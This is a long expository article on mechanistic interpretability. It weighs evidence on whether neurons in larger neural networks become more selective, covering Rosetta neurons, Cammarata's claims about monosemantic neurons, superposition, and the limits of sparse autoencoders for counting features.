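To check the judge, the researchers asked it to predict which of ten new pictures would activate a neuron. It was right 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This was a fairly easy test, since half the pictures were among those that activated the neuron most and half were among those that activated it least. The judge also never saw moderately strong activations, so it could have missed a second meaning there. It called fewer neurons monosemantic when it saw more pictures, but the gap between the two groups remained.

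Because this test counts neurons, a few extreme ones can't produce the trend. But the isolation theory doesn't explain why a larger fraction of Rosetta neurons would meet a fixed standard. In larger models, typical Rosetta neurons may become cleaner, in which case the theory needs revising, or matching may admit fewer poor pairs.

The small Pythia models show how the second explanation could work. Untrained pairs had 51 matches in the smallest model and 106 in the largest. If the trained models contain similar numbers of accidental matches, these make up about 10% of the smallest model's Rosetta neurons but only 2% of the largest's. That alone would make the group look more selective in larger models. The effect should be much weaker in the main comparison, which starts with larger models. Requiring the same minimum correlation at every size could remove more of this doubt.

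### From general text to code and mathematics

If a larger network has room to isolate less important features, more of its Rosetta neurons should respond to specialised material. Dravid and colleagues collected the 20 passages that most activated each Rosetta neuron in the Pythia models and sorted them by document type. They divided each type's share of these passages by its share of all the text. Code made up 12% of the tokens and mathematics 3%.

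Both became more common among the top passages as the models grew, while general prose and conversation became less common. Rosetta neurons in Qwen2.5 shifted the same way, but random samples of other neurons showed no consistent shift in either family. All the Pythia models trained on the same mixture of text, so the larger ones hadn't simply seen more code. This result agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that larger models learn rarer tasks. It also suggests that at least some of the specialised features get their own neurons instead of all sharing mixed ones.

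The measure counts only the strongest activations, so it doesn't show that these neurons are inactive on other inputs. A neuron could respond most strongly to code and still respond moderately to legal texts.

### One neuron for JavaScript

In a more demanding test, the researchers used a single neuron to sort code. They searched the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model for Rosetta neurons whose strongest activations on general text were in JavaScript, and chose the one that responded most strongly. They then applied it to CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions in six programming languages that is about 6% JavaScript. They ranked the functions by the neuron's average activation and kept the top ones until they had as many tokens as the JavaScript portion.

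They scored each selection with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a selection contains most of the JavaScript and little else. For comparison, they used the same rule to choose a neuron from the same layer that also seemed to respond to JavaScript but had no match in the other model. They also trained GPT2-1.5B further on each selection and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript, where lower values mean better predictions.

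| Selection method | F1 | Perplexity after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Non-Rosetta neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Rosetta neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True JavaScript labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The non-Rosetta neuron responded to web programming more broadly, including PHP, which probably explains why its selection improved predictions despite containing little JavaScript.

Prompting the same Pythia model to name the language of each function also gave an F1 of 0.98, so the neuron provided no information that couldn't be obtained from the model's output. But the neuron encoded the answer in a single number halfway through the network, and reading it there was twice as fast. A standard filter based on word patterns reached an F1 of 0.83, even though it was trained on examples of JavaScript.

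This is strong evidence that one neuron in a fairly large model can be highly selective among programming languages. It is weaker evidence about neurons in general, because the researchers tested one neuron of each kind and picked the Rosetta neuron for its strong response to JavaScript. They also used only one model size for the filtering, so the experiment can't show that selectivity rises with scale. A natural next step would be to repeat it with the best JavaScript neuron in every Pythia model.

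### What matching leaves out

Rosetta neurons would probably look more selective than the rest at any model size, because matching neurons across networks favours those with a single feature. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* explains why. Suppose that two networks each assign 1,000 features to 500 neurons at random, two per neuron. The chance that a given pair of features also shares a neuron in the second network is 1 in 999, so on average only about 0.5 of the 500 pairs recur. A neuron with a single feature has a counterpart whenever the other network also gives that feature its own neuron. The gap in selectivity between Rosetta neurons and the rest is therefore largely a consequence of the method, and only its growth with model size is evidence for polarisation.

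Real mixtures may be less random than this. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) found patterns of interference between seemingly unrelated features that recurred in two small language models and also influenced much larger ones. So mixed neurons could match more often than the theory assumes, although the study didn't look for matching neurons.

The method can also miss selective neurons. If a feature matters in only one of the two models, its neuron has no counterpart in the other, however selective it is. Near-copies cause a similar problem, because each neuron can have only one partner. If one model has five similar neurons for a word and the other has three, at least two of the five go unmatched. Gurnee and colleagues found many groups of universal neurons with similar responses, including 105 that responded to the start of a text. If larger models split features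 among more neurons, the share of Rosetta neurons could fall while the share of selective neurons held steady or rose.

Networks can also share a feature without having matching neurons, if each network spreads the feature over several neurons in its own way. *SharedSAE* (2026) reports that a single dictionary of learned directions can be used for several language models, and that labels for these directions often carry over from one model to another. A falling share of Rosetta neurons therefore doesn't mean that large models have less in common.

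Rosetta neurons seem to matter more than their number suggests, as the theory predicts if they carry the most important features. Dravid and colleagues switched off the 2,672 Rosetta neurons in Pythia-160M that had matches in GPT-2, about 7% of the model's neurons. This damaged the model's predictions much more than switching off equal numbers of other neurons from the same layers. Nandan and colleagues reported that in GPT-2 small, removing the roughly 5% of neurons that were universal changed predictions far more than removing all the others. That result is hard to interpret, since it would mean that about 95% of the neurons barely matter.

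Universal neurons also tend to have unusually large weights, so switching one off usually removes more of a layer's output than switching off another neuron. Both experiments used small models, so they don't show whether the selective minority contributes more or less to the output as models grow and its share of neurons shrinks.

### When the trend fails

The isolation theory describes the best way to divide a budget, but not how training would arrive at that division. The early peak in matches is one sign that the process isn't simple. A clearer exception is DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, whose number of Rosetta neurons did not rise steadily with model size. DINOv2 did follow the usual trend in the same kind of comparison.

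DINOv3's training adds a constraint that keeps some statistics of its intermediate representations close to those from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this constraint changes how features are arranged among neurons, but they didn't train the same model with and without the constraint to check. If they are right, size alone wouldn't determine how many selective neurons a model has, and a developer could alter the trend by changing the training objective.

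## The case that neurons are selective at every size

The three arguments so far accept that networks often put unrelated features in one neuron, but disagree about how extra capacity changes this. Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that networks of any size hardly ever combine unrelated features in this way. On this view, a neuron responds to one broad thing in a small network and one narrow thing in a large network. Both neurons are selective, so growth narrows what a neuron responds to without reducing how many unrelated features it combines.

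Cammarata helped establish the view he now rejects, and he presents his new view as a working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

### Two famous examples, re-examined

Much of the early evidence for mixed neurons came from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. One of its neurons responded strongly to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers studied such neurons with feature visualisation, in which an algorithm adjusts a synthetic image step by step to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. In *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay, 高 (2026) explains how this method can mislead. InceptionV1's training pictures include many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appear in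 the synthetic images even when the neuron doesn't depend on them.

Cammarata's team kept the algorithm close to the way real photographs activate the network, and looked for what suppressed the neuron most. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the spray from fireboats activated it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it. The neuron seems to detect a V shape, which cats' faces and the fronts of cars share.

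The second example is a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a group of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car signal among unrelated neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. According to 高's description of the new experiments, the "dog" neurons detect any symmetrical object that faces the camera, and their signal then divides between a circuit for cars and a circuit for dogs. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit that fits the original interpretation.

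These corrections remove two well-known examples of superposition, but they don't show that superposition is rare. A description as broad as "V shape" also needs a stricter test than a set of matching pictures, because many photographs contain a V somewhere. The description is only useful if it also predicts which V-shaped things don't activate the neuron.

### One car neuron or many

The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no neurons that anyone could interpret. Cammarata blames the architecture, which overloaded the later layers, and weak tools, which made the result look worse. When he applied newer architectural changes that help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. If that judgement is right, the share of selective neurons in a layer can rise from almost none to almost all without any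 change in model size.

He then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. The training task rewards splitting a general car neuron into several specific ones, because the standard labels for these photographs distinguish sports cars from minivans and convertibles.

In a more extreme test, according to 高, Cammarata chose an early layer of InceptionV1 that signals could not bypass, cut it from 480 neurons to 10, and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable but broad, whereas they should have been badly mixed if a shortage of neurons leads to arbitrary mixing. One neuron for curves and rings replaced about ten detectors for curves at particular angles, and two neurons for round shapes replaced a range of more specialised ones.

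This is good evidence that a network with too few neurons can merge related features instead of packing unrelated ones together. It is weaker evidence against superposition, because the theory predicts little superposition for common features. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, each feature that was always present either got its own dimension or was not represented. Curves appear somewhere in nearly every photograph, so an early layer is an unlikely place to find superposition. Narrowing a late layer, where the features are rarer, would test the theory better.

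Older networks also provide some evidence against using neurons as units. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* examined AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and found that neurons gave a less complete and less understandable explanation of its activations than principal components did. Cammarata could attribute this to AlexNet's design, as he does with InceptionV1. But selectivity would then depend on the architecture, and the claim that neurons are selective at every size would hold only for networks that learn well.

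### Offshoots instead of arbitrary mixtures

Many neurons respond to things that look unrelated, and Cammarata explains most of these cases by what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron grows offshoots during training, and those grow offshoots of their own. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. 高 describes another example, in which a neuron for rapeseed flowers extends to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

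Under superposition, two features share a neuron because they rarely occur together and so seldom interfere, which makes the combination close to arbitrary. An offshoot shares a neuron with its parent because the two are related, so tracing the path from one response to the next reveals something about what the network has learned.

But people can connect almost anything in a few steps. If each concept has 30 others that readers would accept as related, up to 27,000 concepts are three steps away. An explanation that links rapeseed flowers to broccoli after the fact is therefore weak evidence by itself. It would be stronger evidence if the intermediate responses appeared during training in the predicted order. Cammarata reports that he has watched neurons develop this way, including the least interpretable ones he could find in a retrained InceptionV1. A systematic test would compare the neurons'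 training histories with chains that people invent for randomly paired concepts.

The two explanations also make different predictions about which inputs occur together. If offshoots are the cause, the inputs that activate a neuron should turn up in the same documents more often than chance, as "diy" and "do it yourself" surely do. The usual account of superposition predicts the reverse. But researchers have mostly studied superposition with rare, uncorrelated features, as Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. Real features are often correlated, and a network might let related features overlap and still represent more of them than it has dimensions. Finding that a neuron's responses are related therefore doesn't rule out superposition.

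### What it means for 90% of neuron poles to have one main job

Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and nobody yet understands the remaining 2–4%. He found similar results in much larger models, including Kimi K3.

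A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, show why the two signs need separate treatment in newer models, where a neuron multiplies two weighted sums, $u$ and $g$. The activation is $a = \sigma(g)\,u$, and $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$ when $g$ is large and positive. So for strong activations,

$$a \approx g\,u = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(u+g)^2 - (u-g)^2\big]$$

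The neuron's output is strongly positive when the input lies along the direction for $u+g$ and strongly negative when it lies along the one for $u-g$. These directions are roughly at right angles, so the design gives each neuron two separate triggers.

Counting poles instead of neurons makes selectivity look more common. A neuron that responds to one topic when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two selective poles, although it is polysemantic by the usual definition. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at both poles. Some neurons use only one pole, so the distinction matters less for them.

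The figure also depends on how much of a neuron's activity one counts. Cammarata describes a Donald Trump neuron that activates more weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. A Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to the steam engines of the period. Some of its responses seemed unrelated because his tool looked only at earlier text and missed that the next word was "boat". When he examined small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures. This standard is looser than monosemanticity, since a neuron with several related functions meets it.

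Shabalin and Piotrowski provide the best evidence that the activation threshold matters. They compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are networks trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input through sparse learned features. Their test scores a unit by how easily the texts that activate it can be distinguished from other texts. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the test used only each unit's strongest activations. When the test sampled from the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the transcoder features' scores. Activations from this wider range formed several clusters, each of them coherent.

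Many transcoder features in that layer closely match a single neuron, but such a feature is typically active only about a third as often as the neuron. It seems to respond to only some of the inputs that activate the neuron. A neuron can thus be selective at its highest activations while responding to a mix of inputs at lower ones.

Which part of a neuron's activation range to judge it by depends on the question. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in a related Qwen model have most of their effect on later layers when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that removing most of the weaker activations only modestly harmed the model's predictions. That supports ignoring weak activations when explaining what the model usually does. But a neuron that is selective only when strongly active isn't monosemantic in the strict sense, and weak activations across many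 neurons could add up to a signal that no single neuron carries.

In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure, and the median neuron in a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric. The rise to 90% can't be attributed to model size because the architectures, tools and criteria also changed. Size alone evidently didn't make neurons selective in Claude 3 Sonnet, a large language model from 2024. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that 50 randomly chosen neurons from that model typically responded in several unrelated contexts and were significantly less interpretable than sparse autoencoder features. Perhaps better tools would now find one main function for most of those neurons too, but nobody has reported applying the same audit to small and large language models from one family.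 A blog post by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, promises an independent labelling test of the 90% figure.

### Describing a neuron well enough to predict it

A shared label is convincing only if it lets someone predict what the neuron will do. Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues tested this in November 2026 on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward blocks.

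Tigges and colleagues first asked how many roles a neuron plays. They traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron's important activations and which later neurons used its output. They then grouped these small circuits into modes according to what they computed. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. Neurons with several important modes still had only a small number of them. One neuron, for instance, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

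A mode differs from a feature because it groups activations primarily by their role in the computation, and only secondarily by similarity of meaning in the texts. The number of modes also depends on how finely the method divides the circuits, so a small number proves little by itself. The comparison with random directions, which Tigges and colleagues used as baselines, matters more. A random direction combines many neurons, and there is no reason to expect it to play a single role. If random directions also had one or two modes each, the simplicity would come from the clustering. A large gap would show that neurons are special units, which is what Tigges and colleagues conclude.

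The researchers then wrote a short description of each neuron with the help of AI agents and gave it to a judge model. The judge used it to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. In a second test, the researchers switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with values a model had simulated from the descriptions. This reversed 73% of the damage that could in principle be reversed. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

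The last result is impressive because it shows that a description captures what drives a neuron hardest, but it doesn't show that nothing else drives the neuron. Even with 95% accuracy, most of the passages the judge flags could be wrong. Suppose both kinds of error occur 5% of the time and the neuron is strongly active in 1% of passages. Among 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only 16% of the flagged passages would strongly activate the neuron. Random texts are also easy to rule out. The judge can tell a passage about Colorado from a recipe without knowing whether the neuron also responds to Utah. Passages on topics close to the described one would better test how precise the descriptions are.

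All these results come from one model, and they depend on the texts used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) suggests repeating the tests on gibberish, patterns that a model has to learn from its prompt, and prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A neuron might serve one function in ordinary text and another in inputs like these.

### Judging a neuron by what it writes

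Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, looked instead at what neurons contribute to a model's output. Their companion piece on uses in safety work, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), relies on the fact that a neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, its output weights, to the residual stream. The input determines only the size and sign of that multiple, so any neuron has a consistent direct effect, however varied its inputs are. It is not yet known whether a neuron's vector represents one concept or several.

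Shone and Dunlap interpreted these vectors with a tool called the J-lens and checked their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Its output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, in that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

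This suggests that a network can store more facts than it has neurons without giving any neuron an arbitrary role. A neuron for Colorado and a neuron for state capitals could together contribute to the answer "Denver", and each could take part in many other facts.

The 1% figure doesn't mean that 99% of neurons are monosemantic. For example, the Llama neuron that adds "John" for both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel author passes this test despite its mixed inputs. An automated description of what activates it doesn't mention "John".

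### Why interference may confine superposition to the residual stream

None of these findings explains why a network would avoid superposition in its neurons when it has so many features to represent. Linsefors (2026) offers a reason in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She accepts that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream, which needs much more compression. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, for instance, has about 524,000 neurons that all write to a residual stream of only 4,096 dimensions. That is 128 neurons per dimension, so their output vectors have to overlap.

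Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons as well would produce too much interference. A rough calculation shows how quickly a second source of noise could become harmful. Suppose 100 features are active in the residual stream, each with strength 1 and a random direction. A neuron that reads some other feature picks up interference with a typical size of

$$\sqrt{\frac{100}{4096}} \approx 0.16$$

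If the neuron is inactive for readings below 0.5, and the interference follows a normal distribution, the neuron is wrongly active on about 0.07% of tokens. A layer of 16,384 such neurons would have about 11 false activations per token. If overlap among the neurons adds as much interference again, the typical size of the interference rises to 0.22, the error rate to 1.2%, and the number of false activations per token to about 190, which is more than the number of features actually present.

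A network could correct some of these errors, but Linsefors thinks the drawbacks of doing so would probably outweigh the benefits. She also cites VPD, a method that breaks a model's weights into simpler components. It found fewer active components in MLP layers than there are neurons, whereas superposition should produce more. But the method might miss components that matter on very few tokens.

Some research on small models supports this view. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* examines a toy network that seemed to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons, apparently through superposition. It traces the network's advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs, which also affected the answers the network was trained to give. Without the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

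Other researchers still regard neurons as polysemantic. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, agree with Linsefors that the narrow residual stream causes interference, but assume that each neuron also contributes to several features, depending on context. The three neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for "social security" fit this assumption. Shi and colleagues also describe logical tasks that show a layer can compute more features than it has neurons, at least when few features are active at once.

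This dispute is partly about what counts as a feature. Suppose several neurons each respond to a broad property and together identify "social security". If "social security" counts as a feature, the neurons represent it in a direction that overlaps with those of other features, which is superposition. If only the broad properties count, the same activity is a combination of a few selective signals.

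Linsefors limits her claim to networks at or near full capacity. A network with spare capacity does not need compression anywhere. Her argument predicts little superposition among neurons to begin with, so it gives no reason for them to become less mixed as networks grow.

### Finer tuning at a constant share

If almost all neurons in a small model are selective, their share can't rise much in a larger one. Suppose a model has 1,000 neurons, and 900 of them are selective, each responding to 1% of inputs. A model with 10,000 neurons that divides the same inputs ten times as finely would have 9,000 selective neurons, each responding to 0.1%. Lifetime sparseness would rise from 0.99 to 0.999, but the share of selective neurons would stay at 90%. Cammarata's account therefore predicts that larger models have more finely tuned neurons, but not a larger share of monosemantic ones.

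Some evidence from language models is consistent with finer tuning. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, using 1,500 phrases from web text. For 75.6% of the phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself. In dense models, the best neuron was almost never most active on the phrase, but it was for 20.1% of the phrases in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons. These models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

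In the same study, the share of transcoder features that match single neurons rose with the size of Gemma models, from 3.6% at 1 billion parameters to 17.7% at 27 billion. The transcoders all had the same number of features, but the larger models had more neurons, so a larger fraction of the features could match one. This explains the rise more simply than the idea that neurons become better units with scale.

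Dravid and colleagues found a shrinking share of Rosetta neurons, but this need not contradict Cammarata either. One large network might divide cars by maker and another by body type. Every car neuron in both would be selective, yet few would have a close counterpart in the other network.

The conflict is sharper over their test with GPT-5.4 as a judge, where the fraction of vision neurons without a counterpart that it rated monosemantic fell as models grew. The judge saw only the pictures that activated each neuron most, so weak activations can't explain the disagreement. Cammarata could reply that a judge looking for one visual feature would miss properties such as a V shape, especially without seeing what suppresses the neuron. Applying the same judge to his networks, across their 300-fold range of sizes, would show whether the two groups disagree about the models or about how to interpret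 them.

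## Does the number of features outgrow the number of neurons

Whether mixing fades or persists in larger models depends largely on how the number of features per neuron changes. Suppose a model has 10,000 neurons and 50,000 features, or five features per neuron. A model with ten times as many neurons would have two per neuron if it represented 200,000 features, and ten if it represented 1 million. This ratio is hard to measure because any count of features depends heavily on the tool used to find them.

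### What a sparse autoencoder counts

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder turns a model's activations $x$ into a longer list of latents $z_i$, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat x = c + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ stands for. Training adjusts $e_i$, $b_i$, $c$ and $d_i$ to minimise the average of

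$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises activity. *Scaling Monosemanticity* used this version. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) dropped the penalty and kept only the $k$ largest latents on each token.

Researchers choose the number of latents, so that number alone is not evidence about the model, and it has no natural upper limit. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents and one active at a time could give every possible activation its own latent. It would reconstruct the activations perfectly without revealing any structure in them.

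The number of latents that stay in use looks more informative than the total. In the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 65% of the 34 million latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million live ones. But latents often die because of how the SAE was trained, not because the model has run out of features. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die in some runs, but only 7% in a dictionary of 16 million after they changed the starting weights and the loss. Anthropic also didn't disclose the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, so outsiders can't compare the 12 million with the model's number of neurons.

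An SAE can offer indirect evidence: how large its error is at a given dictionary size, and which known concepts have their own latent.

### Larger models need more latents for the same error

In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained SAEs on a series of models that shared GPT-4's design but differed in size. With 32 active latents per token, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and adding latents reduced the error more slowly. This result is still among the most direct evidence on how the number of features changes with model size.

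For GPT-4 itself, they fitted the error as a function of the number of latents $n$ and the number active, $k$. An error of 1 means that the SAE does no better than always predicting the average activation. At $k = 32$, their fit comes to roughly

$$L \approx 1.5\,n^{-0.16} + 0.20$$

At 16 million latents the first term is about 0.10, and ten times as many latents would lower it only to 0.07. The second term doesn't shrink as the dictionary grows, though it falls slightly if more latents may be active. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise, that sparse latents can't capture well. Losing the part that the SAE misses makes the model's predictions worse. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the 16-million-latent SAE's reconstruction, its predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with 10%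 of GPT-4's compute.

Larger models probably have more features, but the experiment doesn't establish this because it held $k$ fixed, and a larger model may have more features active on each token. Suppose two models each have 1,000 features, with 32 active at a time in one and 64 in the other. An SAE with 1,000 latents and $k = 32$ can describe the first model exactly. To describe the second with 32 active latents, it would need latents that stand for pairs of features. There are 499,500 possible pairs, so the number of latents would rise about 500-fold with no new features. Larger models also usually have a wider residual stream, so the same 32 latents have to explain more dimensions.

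Even if the extra latents do reflect extra features, the comparison doesn't show that the number of features grows faster than the number of neurons. A model with ten times as many neurons might need only five times as many latents.

### How rare a concept a dictionary can reach

*Scaling Monosemanticity* took the other approach and looked for particular concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. But in the largest dictionary, the paper found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, so the model evidently represented more than the dictionary contained.

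They then tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) against dictionaries of 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Whether a concept had its own latent depended closely on how often its name appeared in text. A dictionary became more likely than not to contain a concept at a frequency slightly below

$$f^* \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}$$

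where $N_{\text{live}}$ is the number of live latents. With 12 million live latents, the threshold is a little under one mention per 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. When the researchers rescaled frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

If concept frequencies follow Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, the number of concepts more frequent than $f$ is proportional to $1/f$. The number of features would then grow in proportion to the number of neurons if a model with ten times as many neurons learned concepts ten times as rare. If it learned concepts only five times as rare, it would have half as many features per neuron as the smaller model. Huang and colleagues' experiments show that larger models learn rarer tasks, but not how quickly the lowest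 learnable frequency falls with model size across all the concepts in ordinary text.

One reason not to treat $1/f$ as a count of features is that a model may represent a rare concept only as a combination of more common ones. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives the example of New York City, which could be identified by the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together. A dictionary of a billion latents might then contain a latent for a concept that the model never represents as a single feature.

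The threshold may come from the SAE instead of the model. An SAE gains little from a latent for a feature that rarely appears, however the model uses that feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) showed this with artificial activations whose true features were known. The experiment placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and widely varying frequencies, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents. Three of the four SAE types recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Yet all four types explained 71% of the variance in the activations.

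So different types of SAE can recover 7% or 43% of the true features from the same data, and we can't tell which has happened from a decent reconstruction. The results for Claude 3 Sonnet are still good evidence that the model has more concepts than 12 million latents captured. They are much weaker evidence about the total number of concepts, or about how a larger model would differ.

### Latents that split and return

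A larger dictionary can split a concept into several latents as well as reach rarer concepts. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries also had latents for earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest. A raw count of latents doesn't distinguish splitting from new concepts. The 2025 work on features that vary in many ways suggests that splitting could use up a large part of a dictionary's extra capacity.

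Splitting also interacts with a fault called absorption. Suppose a model has one feature for words that begin with L and another for lions. On the word "lion", an SAE could activate a latent for each. But the sparsity requirement favors fewer active latents, so the SAE can instead add the L direction to the lion latent and leave the general latent off. The general latent then seems to represent words that begin with L, except "lion" and any other words that have their own latents, so its activity no longer matches any feature of the model.

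In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of features, which they call atoms. If the data contain sufficiently varied combinations of atoms, any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many latents at once. They argue that, under further conditions, SAEs of increasing size should therefore recover more and more of the atoms, starting with the most common. If latents could only divide as dictionaries grew, we could learn nothing from larger dictionaries about how many features there are.

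One explanation uses the analogy of a limited vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, they would then need a second new word and have to say "sidewalktree nosidewalk" instead of just "tree", so there is pressure to keep "tree" and "sidewalk" as separate words.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two recent embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the features in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. In some cases, a broad feature became harder to find as the SAEs grew and then returned in a still larger one, as the theory predicts. For hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, one of the two largest SAEs recovered each level best.

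This is the best evidence so far that some latents reflect stable features of a model and not just the size of the dictionary, but it doesn't extend to most latents. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,870 features, or 2% of the number of latents in the largest SAE. We can't tell from the experiment whether the other 98% are rarer atoms or fragments. Peng and colleagues describe the number of atoms as unknown and likely very large. The theory also requires researchers to choose the right number of active latents, which they don't know.

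Another problem is that SAEs trained on the same activations learn different features if only the random seed for their starting weights changes, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. Each SAE may find a different part of a much larger set. An ecologist would then estimate the size of the full set from the overlap. If two SAEs each found 10,000 features and shared 2,000, the full set would have about 50,000. But this calculation assumes that every latent is a real feature and that all features are equally easy to find. Common features are easier to find, which makes the estimate too low, while arbitrary latents that rarely recur make it too high.

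### High scores from nearly random directions

Counting only the latents that pass some test, such as having a short description that predicts when they are active, may not remove the arbitrary ones. Korznikov and colleagues found that such tests poorly separate learned latents from nearly random ones. On activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3 language models, they compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had part of the SAE fixed at random values. In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction throughout training.

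| Test | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing a fact through latents | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Even so, trained latents need not be random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any given direction at right angles to it, so training can still change it a fair amount. The encoder can also learn when to activate each latent. With more than 70,000 latents, some may match a simple concept even if most correspond to nothing in particular.

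A dictionary can score well without containing the model's own features. If the latents of a restricted SAE are about as easy to describe as those of a fully trained one, the number of describable latents isn't a count of the model's features. Shi and colleagues also point out that an SAE can do well on the usual evaluations while splitting one feature into several latents.

### Counting parts of the weights

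Parameter decomposition avoids some of these problems by splitting the model's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, or subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each subcomponent reads the input along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. Training favours subcomponents that add up to the original weights and tries to make as few as possible necessary on any one token. The unnecessary ones must be removable in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the model's output much. To enforce this, the method searches for the combinations whose removal causes the largest error and penalises that error.

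That requirement discourages splitting. If VPD replaced one subcomponent with ten near-copies and marked only one as necessary on each token, the test would sometimes leave all ten on, and the output would be about ten times too large. An SAE has no such test, because its inactive latents are always fully off.

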